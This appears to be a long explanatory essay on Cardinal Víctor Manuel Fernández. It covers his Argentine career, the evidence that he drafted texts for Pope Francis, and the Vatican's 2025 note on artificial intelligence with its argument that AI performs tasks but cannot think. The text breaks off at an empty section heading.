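# Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández: his career and his part in the Vatican's work on artificial intelligence

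## From Argentine priest to head of the Vatican's doctrinal office

Víctor Manuel Fernández (born 18 July 1962) is an Argentine theologian and a cardinal of the Catholic Church. Since September 2023 he has been prefect, or head, of the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican department that promotes and protects Catholic teaching. Dicasteries are the departments of the Roman Curia, the Church's central administration, and the pope appoints their prefects. This one descends from the Roman Inquisition and was called the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith until 2022.

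Fernández helped draft texts for Pope Francis for years before Francis brought him to Rome, and in January 2025 he co-signed *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's note on artificial intelligence. A doctrinal note is a teaching document that a Vatican department issues with the pope's approval. It ranks below an encyclical, a formal teaching letter that a pope issues in his own name. A prefect signs his department's notes as part of his job, so the signature alone is weak evidence about whose ideas are in them.

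The Holy See Press Office's official biography of Fernández is a good source for his posts and dates, but it is nearly useless for judging his influence. It covers his years as dean and then rector of Argentina's pontifical university in one sentence, without dates, and omits the seventeen-month dispute over the rectorship. Evidence on such matters comes from interviews, the press and his critics, and most of these sources have a stake in the answer.

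### Río Cuarto, Rome and Saint Bonaventure

Fernández grew up in Alcira Gigena, a small town in rural Córdoba province, where his father kept a shop. He entered the seminary in 1978 and became a priest of the diocese of Río Cuarto on 15 August 1986. His diocese then sent him to Rome for a licentiate, the degree below a doctorate, because its seminary needed a Bible teacher. He finished it at the Pontifical Gregorian University in 1988. The diocese had allowed him only two years, and he says he saw nothing of Rome in that time. He earned his doctorate in 1990 from the theology faculty of the Pontifical Catholic University of Argentina (UCA) in Buenos Aires.

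The thesis was about the relationship between knowledge and life in Saint Bonaventure, a thirteenth-century Franciscan theologian. In *Life and Doctrine of the Faith*, an interview with the Jesuit editor Spadaro (2023) from the month Fernández took office in Rome, he called Bonaventure his "great teacher", although his seminary training had strictly followed Thomas Aquinas. He said the first thing he learned from Bonaventure was that theology ought to feed people's prayer and change how they live. Bonaventure also held that contemplation is complete only in someone who can find God in other people as well as in private, and that the greatest fruit of all the sciences is charity, meaning love of God and neighbour. Fernández concludes from this that whoever loves best knows best, because love puts the mind in direct contact with what it is trying to understand.

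He had long argued something like this. In the UCA journal *Teología*, Fernández (1998) complained of people who recognise only the educated, systematic route to truth and so come to see themselves as an elite that owns revelation. He used Aquinas and Bonaventure to defend a second route, through experience. Fernández (2009) returned to wisdom from experience in *La experiencia sapiencial y la comunicación del Evangelio*, when he opened the academic year as dean.

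In keeping with these views, Fernández wrote for ordinary believers. By his own count, he has produced more than 100 widely distributed works. One of them, a book of short meditations on the Holy Spirit, has reached 350,000 printed copies. He told Spadaro that demanding scholarship is still necessary. His critics consider his output too light for the office he now holds.

Two of the short books did him lasting damage. While he was a parish priest in Río Cuarto, between 1993 and 2000, he published one on kissing (1995) and one on mysticism and sexual pleasure (1998). They drew little attention until he became prefect. The Vatican left the first off the list of his publications it released with his appointment. The second resurfaced in January 2024, and a conservative Catholic academy asked Francis to dismiss him. Fernández has said that he would not write either book today and that he had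 stopped their reprinting long before.

### The dispute over the rectorship

By 2009 Fernández was dean of theology at the Pontifical Catholic University of Argentina and well known to its chancellor, Cardinal Jorge Mario Bergoglio, the archbishop of Buenos Aires who later became Pope Francis. Bergoglio named him rector on 15 December 2009. The Congregation for Catholic Education, the Vatican department responsible for Catholic universities, withheld the required approval while Fernández answered objections from the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith. He took the oath of office on 20 May 2011.

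The College of Cardinals Report's *Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández*, a long and openly hostile profile, has the fullest account of the objections and gives two versions of them. In one, the trouble began when Fernández spoke to a newspaper in Córdoba province while Argentina was debating same-sex marriage. He opposed such marriages but seemed to leave room for civil unions, and anonymous complaints about his publications then reached Rome from Argentina. In the other, the objections were based on two articles he wrote in *Teología* in 2005 and 2006. The later article would certainly have worried a doctrinal office. In it, Fernández wrote that when a wife whose husband does not practise the faith sees that periods of abstinence are endangering the marriage, "an inflexible refusal to use condoms" puts an external rule ahead of the more serious duty to protect the couple's love and stability.

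Both versions may be true, since a file can hold newspaper cuttings and journal articles. Cardinal Gerhard Müller confirmed in July 2023 that the office had kept a file of theological concerns about Fernández in those years. But Müller did not witness the quarrel as head of the Congregation, because he took over only in 2012, after it had ended. The details come from the profile, which gives no source for them.

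Fernández found the process disrespectful at the time, because he travelled to Rome for a meeting that the Congregation cancelled at the last minute. Bergoglio resented having his judgement questioned. Fernández spoke of the episode more mildly in July 2023, when he was about to take over the same office. He said that it had "even investigated me", that he had spent months clarifying what he really thought, and that the matter had ended serenely. Both sides agree that Rome examined him and then cleared him.

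The episode probably did more for his career than a smooth appointment would have. Bergoglio became pope in March 2013, and on 13 May he made Fernández titular archbishop of Tiburnia. A titular archbishop has the rank but no working diocese, so Fernández could stay on as rector. He was the first UCA rector to become an archbishop. Many observers took the appointment as a rebuke to the people in Rome who had tried to stop him.

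There is much less evidence about what he did as rector. The College of Cardinals Report credits him with several programmes for the poor, including the Coordination for Social Commitment, and with work for Argentina's network of hospices. According to the same profile, he also attacked free-market economic policy so harshly that several companies stopped donating and the university had financial trouble, though there are no figures to check this against. Francis later praised him in general terms for encouraging "a healthy integration of knowledge" at UCA.

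Fernández served on the drafting groups of the two synods on the family, assemblies of bishops that Francis called in 2014 and 2015. During the second, he complained to a journalist that some conservative prelates had been "aggressive, irritated, threatening". In 2017 Argentina's bishops elected him president of their commission on faith and culture. He left UCA in April 2018, after the maximum two terms.

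### La Plata and the Lorenzo case

On 2 June 2018 Francis made him Archbishop of La Plata, which has around 900,000 Catholics. His predecessor, Héctor Aguer, was a conservative and an old opponent of Francis. Aguer had turned 75 only a week before and offered his resignation, as bishops must at that age. Argentine media called the replacement revenge. Pandemic restrictions took up a large part of Fernández's five years there. He restricted the old Latin Mass soon after arriving, then gave its followers their own parish in 2022. He worked with the province's left-wing governor on social projects while publicly opposing the national law that legalised abortion in 2020.

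The most serious complaint about his time as archbishop concerns Eduardo Lorenzo, a priest of the archdiocese who faced five allegations of sexually abusing minors in 2019. Critics accuse Fernández of siding with Lorenzo and leaving him in charge of a parish for several months after new allegations emerged. A court issued a warrant for Lorenzo's arrest later that year, and he killed himself.

In an interview in July 2023, just after his appointment to Rome, Fernández admitted making mistakes in the Lorenzo case. He said the Church's procedures had been less clear in 2019, and that with the experience he had gained since, he would have suspended Lorenzo faster and stayed closer to the victims. He denied any cover-up, saying he had never dismissed the allegations and had taken steps to keep Lorenzo away from the accusers. Anne Barrett Doyle, co-director of the abuse-tracking group BishopAccountability,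 did not accept that a man of his training and experience could have been so unaware, and called his record on abuse "troubling".

Fernández more or less concedes that he was slow and disputes only the reason. That would be serious for any bishop, and it became more serious on 1 July 2023, when Francis put him in charge of a department that also handles cases of clergy who abuse minors.

### Francis's letter of 1 July 2023

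Fernández succeeded Cardinal Luis Ladaria as prefect and also became president of two advisory bodies, the Pontifical Biblical Commission and the International Theological Commission. Unusually, Francis published a letter to Fernández along with the appointment. *Archbishop Fernández named Vatican doctrinal chief* (Coppen, 2023) quotes the letter at length.

In the best-known passage, Francis wrote that the office had in other times "come to use immoral methods", pursuing possible doctrinal errors when it should have been promoting theological knowledge, and that he expected something very different. He ruled out imposing a single way of expressing the faith. He believed that different schools of thought could help the Church to grow, and that such growth would preserve doctrine better than "any mechanism of control".

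Francis's positive instructions to Fernández were broader. He wanted the prefect to guard the faith by deepening people's understanding of it, including on questions raised by "the progress of the sciences and the development of society", a phrase from his 2022 decree reorganising the department. He also told Fernández to check that documents from the Dicastery and other departments had an adequate theological foundation and took in "the recent Magisterium". The Magisterium is the Church's official teaching and the authority of the pope and bishops to give it. The recent teaching was largely Francis's own, so in effect Fernández was to measure these documents against the pope's teaching.

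Fernández told Spadaro that Francis had not abolished the office's task of refuting errors, and that someone who taught that Jesus was not a real man, or that all immigrants should be killed, would need decisive intervention. But he complained that recent decades had produced "controls, yes, but few developments", and asked how many living theologians compared with the great ones of the twentieth century.

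The letter also dealt with abuse. Francis wrote that the Dicastery's disciplinary section had highly competent professionals, so he asked Fernández to put his personal effort into the doctrinal section. Fernández told the faithful of La Plata that he had at first declined the post because he did not feel qualified or trained to lead work on child abuse, but was persuaded by assurances that the specialists could work independently. He remained head of the whole department. The College of Cardinals Report says that Francis removed abuse cases from his purview, which goes further than the letter's request about where he should spend his time.

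Survivors' groups thought the arrangement made things worse. When Francis made Fernández a cardinal on 30 September 2023, which gave him a vote in the election of the next pope, the Survivors Network of those Abused by Priests and Ending Clergy Abuse called the choice disrespectful to Catholic victims everywhere. In a joint statement, they asked the pope to take back the honour and remove Fernández from the Dicastery.

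### Fiducia supplicans

On 18 December 2023, three months after he started work, Fernández published *Fiducia supplicans*, the document most Catholics know him for. It is a declaration, which carries more weight than a note. It allows priests to bless unmarried couples, including same-sex couples, as long as the blessing has no set ritual and does not look like a wedding. It does not change the Church's teaching on marriage.

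The opposition was very large for a text from a Vatican department. *Cardenal Víctor Manuel Fernández*, a profile on the Spanish Catholic news site Infovaticana, which is critical of him, counts at least 25 national or regional bishops' conferences and 46 individual cardinals and bishops who criticised the document or voiced reservations, with the strongest resistance in Africa. On 4 January 2024 Fernández issued a press release to clarify what the declaration did and did not permit.

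Francis approved the document in an audience with Fernández on the day it came out, and papal approval gives the Dicastery's texts their authority. How closely Francis examined such texts is less clear. The best evidence on both sides comes from Fernández himself, in a book about Francis that he published in November 2026. He writes that Francis was going very deaf, that people speaking to him could not be sure he had understood, and that in his last years Francis made an effort to trust his collaborators and to delegate "without demanding many explanations". Infovaticana's *Sordo, intuitivo y sin exigir muchas explicaciones* (2026) emphasizes these lines and points out that Fernández never dates the deafness or identifies the audiences it affected.

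But the same book also describes a case in which Francis clearly directed the work. At an audience on the draft of *Dignitas infinita*, the Dicastery's April 2024 declaration on human dignity, he asked for a powerful statement of every human being's infinite dignity that also showed how various social evils attack it. The staff then revised the whole text to fit. Both stories come from one man with an interest in how people remember this period. Together they suggest that Francis set the direction and left the prefect a good deal of freedom over the wording, though how much may well have varied between documents.

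### Under Leo XIV

Francis died in April 2025, and Fernández was among the cardinals who elected Leo XIV the following month. His opponents had some reason to hope for a new prefect, but press reports still described Fernández as prefect in the last week of November 2026, and there was no sign of a successor in the first days of December.

Leo has been willing to replace officials in other departments. *Pope Leo Strengthens Roman Curia With New Appointments in Key Vatican Dicasteries* (Cardiel, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he replaced the second-ranking officials in departments whose heads he had appointed earlier in the year. That month he also received Fernández three times within a week, on 19, 22 and 25 June, and Infovaticana's *¿Qué se cuece en Roma?* (2026) asked what was going on. The Vatican's bulletins give the dates of such audiences, which show that the prefect has access to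 the pope but not what the pope thinks of his advice.

His most recent official publication, *Venite ad me*, a document on handing on the faith published on 22 October 2026, has drawn little attention. Within days he admitted that he had not expected much of a response, and he asked the Secretariat of State, the department that coordinates the Curia, for help in promoting it, according to The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Fernández admits low interest in his latest document* (2026).

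The book about Francis, *The Private Diary of Pope Francis*, drew far more attention. It appeared under Fernández's name on 24 November 2026 in five languages. It quotes at length from a journal Francis kept between 1992 and 2024, with commentary by Fernández. Altieri (2026), in *Fernandez's 'Diary' book a new chapter in an old story*, advises reading it with some caution, as a friend's interpretation and partly a defence. Fernández's authority to publish it is rather informal. Francis had shown him the volume one evening in late 2024 or early 2025 and murmured something about "edification". Fernández told Piqué (2026), in *Víctor Manuel Fernández, cardenal*, that this was neither an order nor a request.

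Leo's part in the project is the clearest evidence of how he regards Fernández. Fernández told the new pope early on that the writings existed and that he wanted to study them. Leo then had them found and sent to him, according to Catholic World Report's *Cardinal Fernández explains how the book of Pope Francis’ diary came about* (2026). Leo could easily have left them where they were if he had wanted distance from his predecessor's closest theologian. Fernández says the book has Leo's backing. In another interview, which La Prensa's *El cardenal Fernández destacó que León XIV sigue el legado de Francisco* summarises, he said Leo says the same things as Francis in a tone that "provokes less resistance". One would expect this from Francis's prefect, whom Leo kept on. Before publication, Leo had Fernández make small changes, removing some surnames and a few confusing paragraphs about people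 who are still alive.

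## His part in writing Pope Francis's documents

Critics have described Fernández as Pope Francis's ghostwriter since at least 2015, and some of his friends more or less agree. The claim covers several long texts, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. The evidence comes from Fernández himself, from other people, and from comparisons of the papal texts with his earlier articles. These comparisons can show where a sentence came from, but not who put it in the papal text or on whose instructions.

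### Aparecida

The earliest case is the best documented. In May 2007 the bishops of Latin America met at Aparecida, a shrine in Brazil, and Bergoglio chaired the committee that drafted their final document. Fernández attended as a representative of Argentina's priests and wrote letters home almost every day. A Buenos Aires magazine published the letters that July as *Diario de Aparecida (II)*.

On 21 May the organisers added Fernández to the conference's team of experts. The next day Bergoglio asked him to write something on popular religiosity, meaning the pilgrimages, devotions and other ways ordinary people, especially the poor, live their faith. Fernández also reworked chapter seven, on life in Christ and mission, and the first part of chapter eight, on human dignity and the poor. The bishops then sent in 2,440 amendments, many of which contradicted each other. At half past two in the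 morning, with the text due to go to the bishops that day, only Bergoglio, Fernández and two assistant priests were still working. Bergoglio had said he would be satisfied with the whole month's work if the part on popular religiosity survived. It did, and the bishops approved the document by 127 votes to 2.

This is good evidence because Fernández wrote it down at the time, six years before Bergoglio became pope and people had a reason to care who drafted for him. Fernández was more modest that September in *¿Quién cambió el documento de Aparecida y qué quedó en pie?* (2007), where he said that the bishops' own commissions had written the vast majority of the paragraphs. He was then defending the drafting committee against a charge of tampering, so he had a motive to play down its role. But in the letters he also describes mostly reorganising and improving other people's text, and writing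 a few passages of his own. He even admitted that a secretary had deleted three paragraphs by accident and that he had been too tired to check the chapter.

The College of Cardinals Report says Fernández played a key role as Bergoglio's theological adviser, and Downes (2013), introducing an interview with him, called him a key figure in the final drafting of the Aparecida document. Fernández told Downes that Bergoglio, the chairman, had not worried much about perfect wording and had wanted the document to join spirituality with social and missionary commitment.

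### Evangelii gaudium

*Evangelii gaudium*, an apostolic exhortation that Francis published in November 2013, set out the programme of his papacy. Apostolic exhortations rank a little below encyclicals. At the launch the Vatican's spokesman, Federico Lombardi, said that Francis had written it himself in Spanish, mostly during his August holiday, according to the Catholic Herald. The Jesuit magazine America reported that Francis had declined to work from a draft that officials of the Synod of Bishops had given him.

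In a 2018 analysis, Catholic News Agency said that Francis had entrusted the drafting of *Evangelii Gaudium* to Fernández, and that the text cites Fernández's earlier scholarship. Rome Reports' *One year later Evangelii Gaudium is still not taken into account* (2014) also says he helped to draft it. In that report, Fernández praises the document and complains that people have ignored it, but he does not claim any part in writing it.

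These accounts conflict only if Lombardi meant that Francis worked alone. Francis may well have turned down the official draft, asked Fernández for material and written the rest in August, though this is a guess.

The texts give some support to the idea that Fernández contributed. The ethicist Michael Pakaluk (2017), writing for the Catholic news site Crux, found that paragraph 171 of *Evangelii gaudium* reuses a sentence about Thomas Aquinas from an article Fernández published in 1995. Fernández may also have contributed more openly, through the Aparecida document, which Czerny and Barone, in *Evangelii Gaudium: The Joy of the Gospel as Itinerary of a Pontificate*, call a fundamental source for the exhortation. In his letter of 22 May 2007, Fernández planned to present popular religiosity as "a popular spirituality" and to develop a kind of mysticism from it. In paragraph 124 of the exhortation,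 Francis notes with approval that the Latin American bishops call popular piety "popular spirituality" or "the people's mysticism". If that wording is Fernández's, it reached the exhortation through a text that Bergoglio had overseen and 127 bishops had voted for, so Fernández influenced the exhortation here but hardly ghostwrote it.

### Laudato si' and the technocratic paradigm

The evidence of Fernández's involvement is thinnest for *Laudato si'*, Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. National Catholic Register's *Pope Francis Plans to Have Human Ecology Encyclical Finished in March* quotes Francis describing the drafting to journalists that January. Cardinal Peter Turkson, who headed the Vatican's justice and peace department, produced the first draft. Francis worked on it, and then "some theologians worked on the third version". The Secretariat of State and the doctrinal office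 reviewed the result. According to Carbon Brief, a climate news site, Francis spent a week in March on the final text.

Fernández could easily have been one of those theologians, but Francis did not name them. OnePeterFive, a traditionalist site hostile to Francis, claimed that Fernández, not Francis, had written the encyclical. That does not fit with Turkson's draft or with Francis's account. Bishop Mario Toso, who had examined the first draft, told Catholic News Agency that many people had sent in contributions (*Magisterium – not secret authors – had final say on encyclical*). In the version that Angelus News carried, he said nobody could attribute the final text to "hidden" advisers, because it builds on earlier papal teaching. That argument is also weak, because a competent ghostwriter would have built on earlier papal teaching too.

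The question matters because later Vatican texts on AI, including *Antiqua et nova*, use the idea of the "technocratic paradigm", which Francis criticises in the encyclical's third chapter.

Francis begins the chapter by praising what technology has done for medicine, engineering and communications. He criticizes the habit of treating everything as material for technical control, not technology itself. People with this habit see a forest, an animal or a human body as something shapeless that is open to any use. He argues that farmers and builders have always changed nature but used to work with what it offered, whereas people now try to extract as much as they can, which makes unlimited growth look possible. The same habit spreads into economics and politics, where people accept each technical advance for the profit it brings and give too little thought to the harm. Specialists, he says,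 solve the problems in their own fields and lose sight of the whole.

Francis also denied that tools are neutral, since they shape how people live, usually in ways that suit the powerful. He therefore thought a technical fix for each environmental problem would not be enough, because it would leave the underlying habit in place. He wanted people to recover the freedom to limit technology and direct it to better ends.

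No known evidence ties this passage to Fernández, and the available evidence suggests that the idea came from Francis. The encyclical quotes several times from Romano Guardini, an Italian-born German priest and philosopher who wrote about technology and power. The future pope went to Germany in 1986 to work on a doctorate about Guardini, which he never finished. Fernández may have helped with the wording, as he may have with any part of the encyclical, but crediting him with the idea would require more specific evidence.

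### The synods on the family

Francis appointed Fernández to the drafting groups for the synods of 2014 and 2015. The official record confirms that he took part, but does not show which lines he wrote. The bishops voted on each paragraph of the final reports, which limited what any drafter could add on his own.

In one paragraph of the 2015 report, the bishops said that people in irregular situations, such as divorced Catholics who have remarried, are not all equally responsible for their actions. The paragraph passed by one vote more than the two-thirds it needed. Francis quoted it the following spring in *Amoris laetitia*, the exhortation he wrote in response to the synods.

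### Amoris laetitia

In Catholic teaching, a valid marriage lasts until one spouse dies, so someone who divorces and remarries is living in adultery. The Church had long barred such people from Communion unless they abstained from sex. In chapter eight of *Amoris laetitia* (2016), Francis opened a way for some of them to receive Communion.

His argument separates how wrong an act is from how guilty the person is. A mortal sin, the kind that destroys God's grace in someone, requires a serious wrong, full knowledge and deliberate consent. Ignorance, fear, habit or pressure can reduce the knowledge or the consent. The argument leaves the rule unchanged, but a priest cannot conclude that a couple have lost God's grace just because they are breaking the rule, and he has to look at their particular case.

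Fernández had made this argument a decade before. The Italian journalist Sandro Magister (2016) compared key paragraphs of chapter eight with two articles Fernández published in 2005 and 2006, and said Francis's text copied some of their wording. These were apparently the articles that, in one version of the rectorship dispute, had worried Rome. According to CathNews NZ's *Vatican-watcher names Pope Francis's 'ghostwriter'*, Magister described them as a reaction to a 2004 Argentine conference on *Veritatis splendor*, John Paul II's encyclical on moral theology.

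Readers can check Magister's comparison of the texts whatever they think of him. He was a critic of Francis, and the Vatican had withdrawn his press credentials after he helped to publish a leaked draft of *Laudato si'*. The Irish Catholic's *Feeding the rage of the Catholic blogosphere*, which mocks the fuss over Magister's article, accepts that he argued this part convincingly and lists the parallel paragraphs as 300, 301, 302 and 305.

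Pakaluk traced one sentence in paragraph 301 to Fernández's 1995 article on grace and predestination in Saint Paul's letter to the Romans. In it, Fernández wrote that, according to Aquinas, someone can have grace and charity and still not exercise one of the virtues well. Such a person may possess all the virtues but not clearly show one of them, because "contrary dispositions" get in the way of acting on it. Fernández then quoted Aquinas on saints who are said to lack certain virtues because they find them difficult to practise.

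*Amoris laetitia* makes the same points in the same order and leads to the same quotation, with only small changes to the Spanish. It leaves out the contrary dispositions and refers to "infused" moral virtues, which God gives along with grace, unlike those a person builds up by practice.

The sentence supports the chapter's argument by showing that outward conduct does not reliably indicate whether someone has grace. Pakaluk objected that the chapter applies Aquinas's words too broadly, since Aquinas was writing about saints who find it hard to act well, not people who act against a virtue. His objection to the quotation is reasonable, but the argument does not depend on it, because the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, separately says that ignorance, fear and habit can reduce responsibility.

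Pakaluk's other example is much less controversial and probably better evidence of who drafted the text. Paragraph 129, on the joy of making other people happy, follows a magazine essay that Fernández published in 2001, down to its remarks on the cook in the film *Babette's Feast*. The Irish Catholic suggests that Francis may just have remembered an argument of his friend's that he found compelling. That could explain the ideas in chapter eight, but hardly why several lines about a film match a fifteen-year-old magazine essay almost word for word. The simplest explanation is that Fernández drafted these paragraphs and reused his own work, though two examples and Magister's parallels cannot show that he wrote the whole exhortation.

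Fernández has been discreet about his part in writing the documents. His reply to Pakaluk's essay, which Crux printed beneath it, defended his theology and did not mention the borrowing. He said he would never accept that someone without sanctifying grace could receive Communion, but he did accept that a person in an objectively sinful situation might not be guilty. Later in 2017 an interviewer for Periódico Avenida credited him with advising on all three documents. Fernández neither confirmed nor denied it, and explained that Francis wanted to ask people what step towards the good they could take now. Drafters are supposed to keep quiet, so his silence is weak evidence either way.

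### What it means for a pope to be the author

Pakaluk called the reuse plagiarism in a "material, not formal sense". He accepted that Fernández was only reusing his own work, but the exhortation is Francis's, so Francis ended up presenting another man's words as his own. His more serious complaint was about authority, because bishops were telling Catholics who had difficulties with *Amoris laetitia* that it was the Magisterium and they had to accept it. Pakaluk asked whether the reused sentence was the Magisterium or one theologian's speculation. He pointed out that when Francis quotes Martin Luther King, readers give the words the weight due to a wise activist. A footnote to Fernández's article would have let them judge the reused sentence in the same way.

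The usual reply is that popes have always had help, and that a pope becomes the author of a text by signing it and taking responsibility for it, so its authority comes from his office. The Catholic Herald thought it was hardly news that papal documents have several contributors, although these paragraphs were among the most disputed. Francis's first encyclical, *Lumen fidei*, is still his even though, as America noted, it was mostly the work of his predecessor, Benedict XVI.

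This answers most of the complaint about authority. The comparison with King does not quite work, because Francis attributes those words to King, whereas in paragraph 301 he speaks in his own voice. Whoever drafted chapter eight, Francis also confirmed separately that he meant what it implies. The bishops of the Buenos Aires region wrote guidelines saying that some remarried people could receive Communion even where living without sex was not feasible, for example if they believed this would harm the children of the new union. As Fernández told Spadaro, Francis wrote back that there were "no other interpretations", and the Vatican published both texts in its official record as "authentic magisterium". The complaint about scholarship still stands, because *Amoris laetitia* has 391 footnotes and could easily have included one more.

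Pakaluk also worried that Francis and his drafter might have different aims. Fernández ended the 1995 article by saying he firmly trusted that all are saved, and Pakaluk suspected him of slipping that theory into papal teaching. Fernández answered that the article was unconnected to his later work on morality. Even if it was connected, Francis put his name only to the sentences in the exhortation, not to the theory that surrounded them in the old article.

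The ghostwriter label can also make Francis look more dependent on advisers than he was. The Spanish theologian Pedro Castelao, who admires both men, writes in *Resistencia y sumisión* (2025) that he had the impression Francis lacked theological help for most of his papacy. Castelao concedes that this may be an exaggeration. In his account, Francis acted first and left the theory for later, and ten years passed between Francis's remark "who am I to judge" and *Fiducia supplicans*.

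Since Francis's death, Fernández has defended these texts as teaching that still holds. At Leo XIV's meeting of cardinals in January 2026, he presented a paper arguing that *Evangelii gaudium* had not "died with the previous Pontiff". Infovaticana's *Evangelii Gaudium, Tucho version* (2026) ("Tucho" is his nickname) dismissed the paper as an attempt to keep the "spirit of Francis" in charge. That April, Fernández told an Italian newspaper that Leo had asked the cardinals to reread the exhortation, according to Infovaticana's *Fernández defends Francisco's legacy* (2026).

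## How the doctrinal office came to take up artificial intelligence

Other parts of the Vatican were working on artificial intelligence years before the doctrinal office was. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, which studies bioethics, released the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles that Microsoft, Cisco and other technology companies have signed, according to The Catholic Telegraph. The Vatican's academies of sciences brought scientists together to discuss AI. Francis devoted his 2024 messages for the World Day of Peace and the World Day of Social Communications to AI, and he spoke about it at the G7 summit that June. In those months Fernández was working on a document on human dignity.

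### Dignitas infinita

Fernández inherited that project. In his preface to the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), he dates the decision to write it to March 2019. A panel of advisers found the first draft unsatisfactory that October, and the staff started again. In May 2023, two months before his appointment, the Dicastery's members agreed that a later version could be published with some changes. Francis approved that decision on 13 November 2023 but asked for more on poverty, migrants, violence against women, human trafficking, war "and other themes". The staff then shortened the opening and wrote much more about present-day attacks on dignity. National Catholic Register's *Cardinal Fernández* cites a report in the French newspaper La Croix that the first version had dealt only with bioethics and that Fernández "completely revised it" on the pope's instructions.

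Two of the declaration's 66 paragraphs are about "digital violence". They cover fake news, slander, cyberbullying, online pornography and loneliness, largely in quotations from Francis, and they do not mention AI. Digital violence was not among the topics that Fernández says Francis listed, so the idea of including it could have come from Francis, Fernández or the staff. The passage is about what people do to each other online, and a reader could not have predicted from it that the same office would publish a long text on AI nine months later.

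The declaration's account of dignity was more useful for that text. Its main idea is ontological dignity, which every person has by existing as someone God created and loves. People can lose their moral dignity by acting badly, and poverty or illness can make their lives feel undignified, but nothing can take away their ontological dignity. It does not depend on using any ability, so an unconscious person has it in full. The declaration also interprets "rational" in the classical definition of a person broadly, to include loving, choosing and desiring as well as knowing, along with the bodily functions tied to them.

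### A note from two departments

CBCEW's *Bishop Tighe*, an interview that the Catholic bishops' conference of England and Wales republished from Vatican News, has the best account of why the Vatican wanted a note on AI. Paul Tighe is secretary of the culture section at the Dicastery for Culture and Education. He said that ChatGPT had made the subject urgent by giving ordinary users access to AI. Bishops were also asking for guidance during their ad limina visits, their periodic trips to Rome to report to the pope and the Curia. The Church's thinking about AI was scattered across papal messages, academies and departments, so Tighe and his colleagues wanted "something synthetic" that would put it in one place. He added that many people had embraced social media too quickly, without foreseeing the polarisation and fake news.

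When Tighe listed the earlier Vatican work on AI, he mentioned nothing from the doctrinal office. He did not explain why that office should co-sign the note, but his description of the subject suggests a reason. He said people working on AI governance at the United Nations had decided they could not deal with the future of humanity because there were too many different views about it. Tighe thought the ethical questions depended on what it means to be human, and the doctrinal office is responsible for Catholic teaching on that. Under Francis's instructions of July 2023, a long text on human nature from Culture and Education would probably have gone to Fernández for checking anyway, so the idea for the note could have started in either department.

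Francis approved *Antiqua et nova* on 14 January 2025, in an audience with the prefects and secretaries of the two departments that issued it, Fernández's and Tighe's. *Antiqua et nova* came out on 28 January, the feast of Thomas Aquinas. Fernández and his doctrinal secretary, Armando Matteo, signed it for the doctrinal office, and Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça and Tighe signed for Culture and Education.

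Neither the note nor Tighe's interview names a drafter or gives a starting date. The only clue to the timing is a footnote citing the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, an early milestone in AI research, from a web page accessed on 21 October 2024. Work on the text, or at least on its references, was therefore under way by that day. It had probably begun well before then, since the note has 117 paragraphs and more than 200 footnotes.

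Another footnote refers readers to about a hundred pages of *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* for the theology behind the argument. An AI research group that belongs to Tighe's department wrote the book, which was published in 2024. That group is the most likely source for much of the material on AI, though the citation does not show that its members drafted any of it.

### The argument about intelligence

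The two departments argue that "intelligence" does not mean the same thing in AI as in human beings, though people who compare the two usually assume it does. They argue that human intelligence belongs to the whole person. Following Aquinas, they distinguish between *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, and *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgement. A person develops both in a body, through experiences such as illness, emotion and friendship, and uses both to seek truth and goodness as well as to get things done.

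When people call a machine intelligent, they are describing its performance. The departments give the example of the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The test measures performance on certain intellectual tasks, not how the machine produces its answers, so a machine could pass it and still lack most of what people mean when they call each other intelligent. The departments conclude that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that it is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it.

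The departments also think that treating human and artificial intelligence as equivalent is dangerous. If performance is what counts, people may start to value one another by the work they can do, and someone who is unconscious or old and ill would seem to be worth less. They respond with the account of dignity from *Dignitas infinita*.

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind would reject much of this. They hold that what makes something a thought or a belief is what causes it and what it leads to, so anything organised in the right way could have thoughts, whatever it was made of. To a functionalist, the departments seem to settle the question by definition, since they build the body and the soul into the meaning of "intelligence" and then find that machines lack them. Criticising the Turing test also does little to answer the many functionalists who care about what goes on inside a system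 as well as its output.

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar point in front of Leo XIV in May 2026, at the launch of the pope's encyclical on AI. National Catholic Register's *Inside the Launch of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026) quotes him as saying that researchers who study AI models find structures that mirror results from human neuroscience, evidence of introspection, and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief and unease". The departments had complained that the Turing test leaves out how a model produces its answers, and these findings are evidence about that process.

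The departments answer functionalism in a footnote, where they write that even if a future AI appeared truly intelligent, "it would still remain functional in nature". But functionalists think that human minds are functional in nature too, so this only restates the disagreement.

A better reply is to defend the narrower and sound claim that matching outputs do not show matching intelligence. Two students can write out the same proof when one understands it and the other has memorised it, so the proof alone does not show understanding. A functionalist can accept that. Olah's findings do not refute it either, because a state that functionally mirrors fear may or may not involve feeling afraid.

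The claim that no machine could ever think depends on the Christian account of body and soul, or on some other theory in which the right organisation is not enough for a mind. Readers who reject those theories have little reason to accept the claim. The warning about valuing people by their work does not support it, because someone can be a functionalist about minds and still believe that all people have equal worth.

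### What has dated since January 2025

The note's central argument hardly depends on what AI could do when it came out, but some of its descriptions of AI do. The departments described current systems as "narrow AI", typically designed for limited functions such as translating, classifying images or answering questions. They treated a single system that could work in every field as something researchers hoped for. This was already a poor description of ChatGPT, and it is plainly wrong for the leading models of late 2026. One such model can perform all the functions they listed, write large programs and prove new theorems. Their contrast between statistical inference and logical deduction is also dated, because systems that learned by statistical methods now produce long deductive proofs. Their warning that AI programs sometimes give biased or invented information still holds.

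*Antiqua et Nova* states in paragraph 32 that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" or establish authentic relationships. The word "currently" is odd, because if good outputs never show real discernment, better outputs from a later model will not show it either. No new test result could refute this argument, so its defenders need to explain what evidence, if any, could change their minds.

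### Responsibility, work and weapons

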